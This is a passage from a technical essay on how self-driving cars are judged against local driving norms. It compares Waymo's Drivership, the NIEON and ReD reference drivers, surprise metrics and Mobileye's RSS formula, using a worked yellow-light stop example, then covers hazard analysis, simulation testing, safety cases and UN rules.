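Pickford complained that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is unfair in one respect, since a fleet meets far more buses than any single driver does. But a software update can change every car in the fleet, so it is reasonable to expect more from it than from a ticket, which changes one person's behaviour, and to worry when violations continue after the update.

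Public attention probably exaggerated the harm in the Austin ambulance case, where officials found little effect. It can't explain the school bus violations, because the district's cameras recorded every driver, or the San Francisco stoppages, because the count came from Waymo's own data. A low injury rate doesn't make these failures acceptable either. Waymo can fix how its cars behave at school buses while still preventing many injuries at junctions, and preventing those injuries does little to protect children waiting at the buses.

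## Measuring driving against what other road users expect

If a lawful stop startles the driver behind but causes no crash, it appears in neither crash rates nor the violations recorded by police and bus cameras. To assess such a stop, a developer needs a standard for driving behavior. Waymo has published several parts of such a standard since 2022, and Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed a mathematical one in 2017.

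The yellow-light stop described earlier is a useful case for testing them. A robotaxi is travelling at 15 m/s with another car 15 m behind it when the light turns yellow. It brakes at 4 m/s² and stops at the line, whereas local drivers would have gone through.

### What drivers will do, ought to do and could do

Waymo calls good driving behaviour "Drivership" and defines "good" by what society expects. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) starts from Bicchieri's distinction between empirical and normative expectations and adds "furtherance" expectations, beliefs about what drivers could do to improve the road system. Four of the paper's seven co-authors work at Waymo. Another, Melissa Cefkin, did the Nissan fieldwork and is now at Santa Clara University.

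The paper illustrates the difference with a minor collision on a freeway. The empirical expectation may be that the other driver will leave the scene. The normative one is that both drivers should pull onto the shoulder. But it would be safer for both to take the next exit and stop there, because a car on the shoulder can cause a second crash. That is a furtherance expectation, and it could become normal in time, as wearing seat belts did after years of campaigns.

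Drivership is based on normative expectations (what people think drivers should do), as long as most people share them and a driver can feasibly meet them. For example, the average passenger car needs 132 feet to stop from 60 mph, so nobody can reasonably demand that it stop in 75. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues avoid using empirical expectations (what people think drivers will actually do) as the standard for obeying traffic rules, because so many people break those rules. A robotaxi that keeps to the speed limit while everyone else speeds can therefore meet the standard, even though the drivers around it expect something different.

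The concept also covers manners, though a manoeuvre must be safe to count as good driving and need not be courteous. What counts as discourteous depends on the place. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues observe that a lane change that feels like being cut off in one region may be normal and necessary in another. They leave how expectations vary between places for later work.

### When a risk counts as reasonable

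A safety case has to show that a system poses no unreasonable risk, and international standards define "unreasonable" in terms of society's moral concepts. Drivership is meant to supply those concepts for driving behaviour. If a car drives properly, the remaining risk can count as reasonable even if a severe collision follows. Developers should prioritize events that combine improper driving with a risk of harm.

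Whether the yellow-light stop is such an event depends on what people think a driver ought to do. If they think the robotaxi should stop, it drove properly, and the risk to the driver behind is reasonable. If they think a car so near the line should keep going when another driver is close behind, the stop is improper and dangerous. If the road behind is empty, the stop may be poor driving but poses no risk of this kind.

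The robotaxi moves the same way in the first two verdicts, so someone has to find out what people think to tell them apart. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single source for this, and suggest traffic rules, training materials for new drivers, research and interviews. They also accept that some behaviour has no settled norm, such as hands-free phone calls. Late stops at yellow lights may well be another example. A developer choosing among these sources has much freedom to reach the answer it prefers.

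They point to two of Waymo's existing tools for the parts of Drivership that can be calculated. One tests how well a car responds to a conflict, and the other measures how much the car's movements surprise people.

### NIEON, the driver who is always paying attention

NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict", is a computational reference model of a competent human driver. The modeled driver is always sober and looking at the right thing when another road user does something surprising. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that no real driver is that consistent.

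The timing of its response comes from *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* by Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022). They reject a fixed reaction time, partly because the scenario's set-up, mainly the gap between the cars, explained 88% of the variation in average response times across published braking experiments. In their account, a driver starts with a belief, such as "the car ahead will keep going", and responds once enough surprising evidence has built up against it.

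People prepare the inputs by hand. For each type of conflict, Waymo defines the driver's initial belief and the surprising alternative. Following written guidelines, annotators then mark when the surprising evidence begins (T₁) and when its build-up ends (T₂). The interval between them is the ramp-up time, and the response time is a straight-line function of it:

response time = c + k × (T₂ − T₁)

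The researchers estimated c and k from real crashes and near-crashes in SHRP2, an American study that put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars. To illustrate with invented values, let c be 0.5 seconds and k be 0.7. If a car ahead brakes hard and the evidence builds up in 0.4 seconds, NIEON responds 0.78 seconds after T₁. If the evidence takes 2 seconds, NIEON responds 1.9 seconds after T₁.

NIEON then brakes, increasing its deceleration by 30 m/s² every second until it reaches a maximum of 8.3 m/s² after 0.28 seconds. From 15 m/s it would stop in about 16 m. Waymo also simulates it braking while swerving to each side. In a swerve it steers towards a point 4 m to the side and, at 15 m/s, 17 m ahead. Swerves that leave the road or hit a kerb don't count.

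To pass, Waymo's software has to compare well with NIEON on collisions and on collisions that cause injury. Waymo controls how strict the test is by choosing NIEON's response time, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). At 15 m/s, shortening the response time by 0.2 seconds would give NIEON another 3 m in which to brake, making it harder to beat. Waymo says it bases the choice on a minimum level of acceptable risk and combines this test with others.

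NIEON also starts with the automated car's speed and position from just before the conflict. This isolates the emergency response, which is useful for engineers, but the comparison doesn't penalize the automated car for driving too fast for the street. Waymo's comparison for the Santa Monica collision has the same limitation if it used NIEON or a similar model.

NIEON cannot be used to judge the robotaxi's yellow-light stop, because it tests only the responder in a conflict, and the robotaxi is not the one that needs to respond. Scanlon and colleagues left out crashes in which a following driver ran into the automated car, since braking or swerving would not have helped. They do recognise that a lead car can start a conflict by stopping unexpectedly, and they would call that car the "initiator", a label they keep separate from fault and right of way.

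### How Waymo's software compared with NIEON

In the main published comparison, from 2022, Scanlon and colleagues began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them, and 72 met the conditions for simulation. The researchers replaced one of the original drivers with Waymo's software, then looked for cases where it had to brake or steer urgently because of what someone else did.

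In the 16 such conflicts, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The injury estimates are more informative because they also account for slower impacts. Waymo's software removed 93% of the serious-injury risk and NIEON removed 84%, so less than half as much risk remained with Waymo's software. It also did better than NIEON in every case.

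The sample is small and comes from one suburb. The SAE International edition, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), has the same counts, so it adds no evidence about newer software. Waymo (2022) also reported that its software performed at least as well as NIEON in its wider programme of collision-avoidance tests.

### A newer model that chooses its own manoeuvre

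In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced the Reference Driver (ReD), a more advanced model than NIEON. NIEON mainly estimates when a person would respond, while ReD also estimates what the person would do and can change its plan as the situation develops. ReD needs no human annotators, so Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated driver that keeps a set of possible futures for the other vehicle, weighted towards those in which that vehicle follows norms such as staying in its lane. At each step, the model calculates how badly the current plan is likely to turn out. It adds up these scores as accumulated surprise and makes a new plan when the total reaches a threshold. In one run, a car ahead braked hard at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds. The simulated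 driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to move from one pedal to the other, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* describes a model that researchers tuned by hand on two scenarios and then tested on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path. The human data came from a separate simulator study in Guelph, Canada. The paper reports that the model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's. This is good evidence that the model generalises to at least one new kind of conflict.

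One of the tuning scenarios shows how expectations can delay a response. An oncoming car drifts across the centre line and heads for the driver. Most of the human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs, partly because it gave too much weight to futures in which the other car returned to its own lane. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) similarly finds that drivers in head-on emergencies wait before they respond, a delay that general assumptions about reaction times fail to capture.

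Matching people this closely makes the model realistic, but it weakens the case for using it as a standard. Waymo describes ReD as a "careful, competent" driver, but the researchers fitted it to the behaviour of ordinary participants. They also limited how many plans it could consider, to reflect human limits. When they let it consider ten times as many, it crashed in 52% of the runs instead of 82%. An automated car that crashed in 70% of these encounters would do better than the published version but worse than the version that considered more plans.

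Schumann and colleagues say that driving norms depend on culture, but they programmed only a few general ones for each scenario, such as giving way to traffic with priority. Like the visitor, a simulated driver with that norm would not anticipate a Pittsburgh left.

### Computing surprise from a prediction

NIEON and ReD respond to other people's surprising behaviour. To find out whether an automated car is itself surprising, a developer needs a prediction of what the car was likely to do. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues use a machine-learning model trained on recorded traffic. It uses lanes, stop lines, traffic lights and recent movements to predict where a vehicle will be at each moment over the next few seconds. The prediction is a probability distribution made up of several bell curves, one for each likely path.

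Residual Information, their measure that equals zero for the most likely outcome, uses the vehicle's actual position, x:

Residual Information = ln(highest predicted density ÷ predicted density at x)

One second after the light changes, the robotaxi has travelled 13 m because it braked at 4 m/s². It would have travelled 15 m if it had kept going. Suppose the model made its prediction when the light changed, and that each path has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The score depends on how many local drivers stop in this situation.

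| Share of local drivers who stop | Predicted paths | Score when the robotaxi stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | One curve, centred on 15 m | (2 ÷ 0.5)² ÷ 2 = 8 |
| 5% | 95% at 15 m, 5% at 13 m | ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.9 |
| 50% | Equal curves at 15 m and 13 m | 0 |

Of these methods, this one can account for local norms most directly. But a model trained on recordings of drivers in one city would give misleading scores in another. And if many of the recorded cars were robotaxis, the model might learn to predict their stops, even though those stops would still surprise a driver who had never encountered a robotaxi.

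A second measure, Antithesis, compares two predictions of the same future moment, made before and after new evidence. It counts only outcomes that were outside expectations and have become more likely. Suppose the robotaxi's first touch of the brakes raises the probability of a stop from 5% to 90%. Antithesis is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.05), or 2.6. If the probability had started at 50%, Antithesis would be zero, because a stop would already have been within expectations. Antithesis can detect braking earlier, since hard braking changes the prediction well before the car is far from its expected position.

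Neither measure has a natural threshold above which a manoeuvre is too surprising. In the two encounters that Dinparastdjadid and colleagues analysed, the peak in Antithesis was higher when they compared predictions made further apart in time. A developer therefore has to choose both the settings and the threshold.

Surprise is different from danger, because a sudden stop gets the same surprise score whether the next car is 5 m or 100 m behind. In *Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, Mao (2026) tested the surprise measures and a simple check of the time gap on cut-ins recorded on highways. Together they flagged 1,225 cut-ins. Both methods flagged 941 of these, and only nine were flagged by the surprise measures alone. Mao also scored how well each measure ranked risky cut-ins above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect. The time gap scored 0.982,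 and the surprise measures Antithesis and Residual Information scored 0.949 and 0.781.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to surprise. Mao labelled cut-ins as risky partly by their time gap, which favours time gap as a measure. The predictions were also based on every vehicle keeping a constant speed and direction, a much cruder method than Waymo's model. The result still suggests that a developer should use surprise together with a measure of distance.

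The surprise measures can also conflict with Drivership, because the prediction model learns what drivers do, while Drivership describes what they should do. A robotaxi that obeys the speed limit in fast traffic could get a high surprise score for complying with Drivership. The developer could reduce the surprise by making the car speed up, but then it would no longer meet Drivership's standard, and keeping to the limit would leave some of the hazard in place.

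### A formula for following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present Mobileye's approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which aims to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into rules that a computer can check. RSS avoids predicting what people will probably do. The paper begins with five rules, including "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken".

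The first becomes a minimum distance. The formula assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might, while the car behind speeds up until its driver responds and then brakes to a stop:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b₁ − v₂² ÷ 2b₂

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum safe gap, from the rear car's front bumper to the front car's rear bumper (zero if the formula gives a negative number) | To be calculated |
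| v₁, v₂ | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 15 m/s each |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a | Most the rear car may accelerate during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b₁ | Least the rear car must brake afterwards | 6 m/s² |
| b₂ | Hardest the front car is assumed to brake | 8 m/s² |

The rear car travels 15 + 1 = 16 m before it responds, by which time it is going 17 m/s. It needs another 17² ÷ 12 = 24.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 15² ÷ 16 = 14.1 m. The safe distance is therefore 16 + 24.1 − 14.1, or about 26 m.

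When the gap falls below this distance, the situation is "dangerous", and the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake by at least b₁ until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does so will never hit the car in front, assuming that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b₂. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, says RSS is meant more to break safety down into conditions that can be checked than to explain how to drive.

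The driver behind the robotaxi was 15 m away before the light changed, which was 11 m too close, so under the rule she is responsible for the collision. The formula includes the hardest braking she should have been prepared for, but it has no term for how hard the robotaxi braked or whether it had a good reason, so the result would be the same whether it stopped for a child or for nothing.

Whether 15 m is too close depends heavily on b₂. If drivers could assume that the car in front would never brake harder than 4 m/s², she would have needed only about 12 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. They note that a very high b₂ would make cars so defensive that traffic could not flow normally.

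Real drivers often keep much less distance than the example requires. At 30 m/s, the same values give a safe distance of 60 m, or 2.0 seconds, but highway drivers around Ann Arbor left 1.42 seconds on average. A typical driver would break a rule this strict for most of a journey, so the rule would do little to distinguish a careless follower from one facing a stop so sudden that almost any driver would have hit the car ahead.

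Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered giving the front car a duty as well, such as speeding up a little when somebody approaches fast from behind. They rejected this because the front car might need to brake for a vehicle ahead at the same moment. Without that duty, a car can consider each of its neighbours separately and obey the strictest limit, which makes the rules much easier to compute and to prove. However, the calculation then ignores a car's effect on the driver behind.

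### The same stop under each standard

| | Who sets the standard | Local variation | Harm to others | Verdict on the yellow-light stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivership | The developer, from its reading of what society expects | Yes in principle, but no method yet | Can count, including later crashes | Depends on whether people think it should stop |
| NIEON | Waymo, from human data and a response time it chooses | Not included | Only in the tested car's own collisions | None |
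| Computed surprise | The recorded traffic, plus the developer's settings and threshold | Yes, if the recordings are local | Detects a surprising act without contact, but not the harm | Surprising where most drivers go through |
| RSS | Mobileye wrote the rules and wants regulators to set the values | Only if regulators choose different values | A car must avoid an accident only if it won't cause another | The driver behind was too close |

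If the stop had instead induced a crash in which a third car hit the car behind the robotaxi, a NIEON analysis would exclude that crash, and the third driver would be responsible under the RSS distance rule. A surprise score could flag the robotaxi's braking as unusual, but someone would still have to determine whether the braking contributed to the crash.

### Should developers write their own yardsticks?

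Waymo wrote the driving software, the model that software must outperform and the rule for passing the test. Johan Engström of Waymo co-wrote the papers on response timing, computed surprise, ReD and Drivership. A company that controls the strictness of its own test could make the test easier without anyone outside noticing, though this doesn't make the work wrong.

Independent testing has found inaccuracies in reference models from other organisations. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues report that Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman tested two models from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, one of them developed by Japan's carmakers. Both were supposed to represent a skilled driver. Compared with real drivers in SHRP2, the Japanese model generally responded later and the other responded earlier. An automated car could therefore respond sooner than the Japanese model but still later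 than an ordinary attentive person.

Particle News' *Waymo and TU Delft Publish Reference Driver to Model Human Precrash Behavior* reports that independent researchers and safety experts want outside access to ReD, the model Waymo developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo has partly provided this by releasing the research code under a licence that allows academic benchmarking. Researchers can now check whether the simulated driver behaves like a person, but to repeat Waymo's comparison they would also need Waymo's driving software and test scenarios. The licence is non-commercial, so a rival developer probably couldn't use the code to decide whether its own cars were ready.

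Waymo also says it is working with regulators and SAE International to agree on reference models, and SAE has been drafting a recommended practice. An agreed response time would stop each company from choosing its own. But the draft covers how automated cars perform in traffic conflicts, so it may not help much with a car that handles every conflict well but causes some of them by stopping where other road users don't expect it to.

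## Looking for these hazards before deployment

Developers can measure a yellow-light stop against a standard only if someone first suspects that the stop could be dangerous and includes it in a test. Developers generally identify hazards, build scenarios around them, test the car, estimate the remaining risk and then decide whether to deploy. They can overlook a local norm at any of these stages.

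### Hazards in a system that works as designed

Many safety analyses look for faults, such as a failed sensor or a software crash. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs without a fault, because the system's design or abilities fall short in some situation. Engineers who follow it sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They change the design to reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk from those is also low. A late stop at a yellow light may be an unknown hazard to a developer that has never studied a town's driving habits, until someone who drives there describes it.

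Analysts can search for such hazards using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. They begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries, and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, each of which gives commands, receives feedback and relies on a model of what it controls. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, end it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out why a controller might act in these unsafe ways.

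At a yellow light, the command is to brake. If the robotaxi doesn't brake, it may run a red light, but if it brakes late and hard, the car behind may hit it. Analysts can also treat the driver behind as a controller, with her own model of what the robotaxi will do. They can then describe a collision in which the brakes, sensors and software all work as intended, but the software and the driver each wrongly predict what the other will do. The table applies the method to the earlier example.

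| Part of the analysis | The car stops at a yellow light where local drivers continue |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action | The car brakes at 4 m/s² to stop at the line |
| Context | It is going 15 m/s, 28 m from the line, with another car 15 m behind, and most local drivers would go through |
| Possible harm | The car behind hits it, or manages to stop and a third car hits that one |
| Cause | The software considers only the distance to the line, or assumes that the driver behind expects a stop |
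| Safeguard | Slow down earlier when the light may change, take account of the gap behind, and continue where that is lawful and the junction is clear |
| Test | Vary the speed, the gap behind and the share of local drivers who stop, and count collisions, hard braking behind the car and entries on red |

The test counts entries on red because the safeguard could create a different hazard. A car that continues more readily will sometimes enter the junction too late and risk a side impact. STPA prompts analysts to ask when braking is unsafe, but to answer that question they also need to know how local drivers behave.

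Waymo's published process includes this kind of work. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) lists behavioural hazard analysis alongside scenario-based testing and simulated deployments. Waymo (2023) assesses behavioural hazards separately from hazards in the system's architecture and hazards that arise in service.

### Where test scenarios come from

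Crash records help developers decide which kinds of collision to test. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, University of Michigan researchers chose 14 driving tasks for Autoware.Universe, the open-source system described earlier. The tasks covered crash types that made up 63.3% of all crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. But a category such as "rear-end" doesn't show whether the car in front stopped where local drivers would have kept going.

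Recordings of ordinary driving provide realistic speeds and distances. The Michigan researchers took 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset and ranked possible cases by how hard the automated car would have to brake, compared with how hard people had braked. They chose 36 test cases, sampling more densely where the risk was high. They left out cases in which nobody could have avoided a collision or the car had to do little or nothing. Leaving out the easy cases saves time, but needless braking would be most obvious in those cases.

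Experts can add scenarios from standards, existing lists and their own experience, but they can miss some even where the law is clear, as Waymo's school-bus failures suggest.

A local habit may be missing from all of these sources. Recordings from Phoenix won't contain many Pittsburgh lefts, and even local recordings may be too short. If drivers turn left ahead of oncoming traffic at one green light in 200, a recording of 300 green lights has a 22% chance of containing no example.

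Researchers may also remove a local habit when they filter their data. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) points out that recordings of everyday driving seldom contain crashes, so researchers have a good reason to select hard braking and narrow gaps. But when both drivers expect a Pittsburgh left, it goes smoothly and nobody brakes hard, so a filter for dangerous moments would discard it.

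### Simulated drivers who react

The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay a recording and put the automated car in place of one of the recorded vehicles. The other drivers then repeat exactly what they did in the recording, whatever the automated car does. If the recorded car went through a yellow light and the automated car stops, the replayed driver behind will run into it without braking. The simulation will record a crash even if a real driver would have stopped in time.

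*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) measured this problem in 2,636 scenarios where the automated car departs from the recording. In 937 of them, the car follows much the same path but speeds up, slows down or stops. With replayed traffic, at least one vehicle collided with the automated car in 83.46% of the scenarios. The researchers chose scenarios with conflicts that reasonable drivers could resolve, so replay would not fail this often in ordinary traffic. It would fail most often in tests of unexpected driving, where the other driver's response matters most.

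Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained driving software by having it practise with copies of itself. Because such software can learn conventions that don't work with people, they trained another version that also had to keep its driving similar to 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They tested both versions in replayed human traffic. Researchers who test this way can discount the collisions that replayed cars cause, but they then lose information about hits from behind.

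| Share of test scenarios with a collision | No human data | 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car at fault | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Automated car not at fault | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |

The human data clearly reduced the collisions for which the automated car was at fault. The rise in other collisions, whose figures in the table were calculated by subtraction, is less certain. These collisions include replayed cars hitting the automated car from behind, which Cornelisse and colleagues regard as effectively unavoidable in this kind of test. They also show the version with human data waiting for others to pass, where the other version squeezes through narrow gaps. The extra collisions might occur only because replayed cars don't react to a waiting car, or they might indicate that real drivers would find the waiting unexpected. Replay can't distinguish between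 these explanations.

Some simulators use rule-based models of other drivers, which may, for example, always adjust their speed to keep a safe gap. *Controllable risk scenario generation* describes such models as overly accommodating and less varied than human drivers. An abrupt stop at a yellow light will look safe if the simulated driver behind always leaves enough room.

Other simulators use models that learn from recordings how drivers behave, so the simulated drivers can respond to the automated car. Zhang and colleagues tested six of these models. In replay, an average of 0.98 vehicles per scenario were at fault for hitting the automated car. The three best models reduced this to 0.14, and the worst to 0.62. Models generally did better when they updated their plans more than once a second, because they received information about the automated car's actions sooner.

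### Measuring realism

The most widely used test of such models is probably the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to *ECoSim* (2026), a model has to simulate up to 128 road users for eight seconds and produce 32 possible futures for each scenario. The scoring then estimates how likely the recorded traffic would have been, given those futures, by comparing features such as speed, distance to other vehicles and distance to the edge of the road. If a recorded driver kept going at a yellow light, a model will generally score better if she keeps going in 30 of its 32 futures than if she stops in 30.

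The combined score runs from 0 to 1. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 2025 scores of 0.7855 for SMART-R1 and 0.7200 for VBD, two models that learn from recordings. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for the rule-based simulator SUMO on the 2024 version. Scores from the two years are not directly comparable because Waymo changed the scoring. For example, it added a check for running red lights, which counts for 5% of the 2025 score, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025).

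A high score does not show that simulated drivers will respond well to a strange manoeuvre. In the challenge, the model controls every vehicle, including the automated car, so it can coordinate their movements to avoid collisions. Three of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested had only about 0.01 at-fault collisions per scenario under those conditions, but 0.14 when the automated car acted independently. A more realistic model can also be less responsive. A model called CTG stayed closer to the recorded paths than MTR did, with an average deviation of 1.94 m against 2.55 m, but MTR's simulated drivers hit the automated car only about a quarter as often.

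A simulator with fewer collisions is not always more realistic, because some real drivers do hit a car that stops unexpectedly. If simulated drivers always avoided that car, the simulator would get a perfect collision score from Zhang and colleagues but be useless for finding this hazard. Testers need simulated drivers who crash about as often as people do in the same situation.

### Testing the car and estimating the remaining risk

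In the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, the Michigan researchers say tests should cover the dangers a car creates, such as hard braking that leads to a rear-end crash, as well as those it responds to. Their assessment combines set driving tasks, similar to a human driving test, with long drives in simulated traffic.

To pass a driving task, the car must avoid a collision in all three runs of every case. The researchers choose enough cases to reach 95% confidence, assuming that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 tasks. It failed the task closest to a Pittsburgh left, in which another car turns left across its path, and collided in 56% of those runs. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all five cases of the same task on a test track. In the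 case the researchers describe in detail, it stopped and let the turning car go first.

The set tasks are much less useful for judging the yellow-light stop. Autoware made the right decision in all 40 traffic-light cases, but those cases involved no other car and varied only how soon the car would reach the stop line. In the cut-in task, it was overcautious in 81% of runs and still passed, because the researchers' grades for excessive caution do not affect whether a car passes.

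The simulated traffic includes drivers who can hit the car from behind. Each simulated driver has some chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. The researchers adjusted these errors until the simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. In about 3,500 laps, Autoware had an estimated 3,010 crashes per million miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware received the positions of other vehicles directly, so poor perception can't explain the result. This is evidence that the test can expose bad driving, but it doesn't show that commercial robotaxis drive this badly.

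During the long drives, Autoware also stopped unexpectedly in a junction while turning left on a green light, blocking traffic. It had predicted that a car on the cross street would keep going, although that car faced a red light.

Crashes are rare, so a simulation of ordinary traffic would spend nearly all its time on safe driving. The researchers make dangerous behaviour more common and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose a distracted driver is close behind the robotaxi at one yellow light in 1,000, and that such a driver hits it 20% of the time. If the simulation puts a distracted driver there in half its runs, 1,000 runs will produce about 100 crashes. Each one counts as 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 of a crash, so the estimate is 0.2 crashes in 1,000 yellow lights, or one in 5,000.

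This estimate is correct only for the traffic in the simulation. If local drivers are so sure the robotaxi will go through that one in 100 is equally slow to respond, the true figure is one crash in 500. The Michigan simulation, as the researchers describe it, has two weaknesses here. Its drivers crash because they overlook a vehicle, and they are no more likely to do so when the automated car does something surprising. The method also concentrates on the vehicle most likely to hit the automated car, so it is less efficient at finding induced crashes between other vehicles.

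### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

A developer brings this evidence together in a safety case. For yellow lights in a new city, the developer might claim that the car's stops do not expose following drivers to unreasonable risk. It might support this claim by arguing that the car brakes gently when somebody is close behind and that simulated drivers rarely hit it. The evidence would include the test results and a reason to believe that the simulated drivers resemble those in the city. An outsider who knows the city could dispute that resemblance without seeing the car's software.

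UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, covers interactions with people and other road users. It does not set a pass mark for driving, so developers have to choose and defend their own. Engineers can treat a surprising stop as a hazard under either UL 4600 or ISO 21448, so the Michigan researchers seem to go too far when they criticise both standards for concentrating on the vehicle's own functions instead of its effect on traffic. But neither standard limits how often a car may surprise the driver behind it.

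*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes criteria for a car's total risk from criteria for its risk in particular scenarios. The distinction matters for local norms because a car could have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall and still exceed a reasonable limit on crashes at yellow lights.

Waymo's framework could accommodate both. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) classifies behavioural risks partly by how severe a collision could be and by the car's role in the conflict, so Waymo could set a separate limit for conflicts that its own car starts. Waymo now uses twelve criteria to decide whether a deployment is ready. According to the company's statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025), the criteria together must show strong performance for the intended use and location.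 Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to make this decision.

Under one published criterion for behavioural risk, Waymo's software must compare well with NIEON, the company's model of an attentive driver. Waymo checks this itself. The Michigan criterion, no collision in any run, is simpler, and outside researchers can check it without access to the software. Neither criterion would fail a car for stopping late at a yellow light with someone close behind.

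Regulators provide another check. California's DMV has to approve the area where a company deploys its cars. It approved a change to Waymo's area on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. But approval doesn't mean the DMV has repeated the company's tests.

The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must have audited safety processes, test their systems credibly and provide structured evidence that they pose no unreasonable risk (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). They must also monitor the cars in service. The tests must include simulation, track driving and driving on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs,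 *ADS*, 2026). China is preparing mandatory national standards that add more detailed technical requirements to the UN rules, according to a Chinese ministry's account in Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

The UN rules require a car to be at least as safe as a human driver but demand relatively little driving skill, according to the German trade publication Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*. Earlier UN guidelines tested cars against models of a "competent and careful" driver when another vehicle cut in or the vehicle ahead slowed down. These tests would not reveal whether the cars' own manoeuvres surprise people. Much may depend on what evidence authorities accept. UN experts were still drafting guidance on this in spring 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document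 on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Experts disagree about the right behaviour

Whoever writes a test has to decide what the car should do, and experts don't always agree. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They showed the specialists a video of an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. The opposite lane is empty, but the car isn't allowed to cross the solid double yellow lines to enter it, and the passenger has an important meeting.

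Some of the experts distinguished what the car would do from what it should do, much as Bicchieri separates empirical from normative expectations. Only one, a specialist in the law, said it should stay behind the cyclist. At least six gave reasons for overtaking. Some thought waiting would disrupt traffic and create risks, or that a car close behind would make the cyclist uncomfortable. These numbers don't show how the whole group would divide on the question, because the researchers asked for predictions and did not ask everyone what the car should do. They also cite one human-factors expert as supporting both overtaking and strict rule-following.

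The experts disagreed partly about the law. A British consultant expected the car to overtake because British drivers may do so if the cyclist is going slower than 10 mph. Experts concerned about safety also reached opposite conclusions. One expected the car to stay behind to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another wanted it to overtake to keep traffic moving.

Whether the experts favoured the law or local habits sometimes depended on the situation. An American safety consultant thought automated cars should match the speed of traffic when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous, but should obey the rules at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore them. A social scientist wanted cars to adapt to local customs about who yields.

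Five experts expected a human driver to take over and pass the cyclist. A robotaxi has no driver, so its developer must decide in advance whether crossing the lines counts as a success or a failure.

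## Adapting to a new city and deciding which local habits to copy

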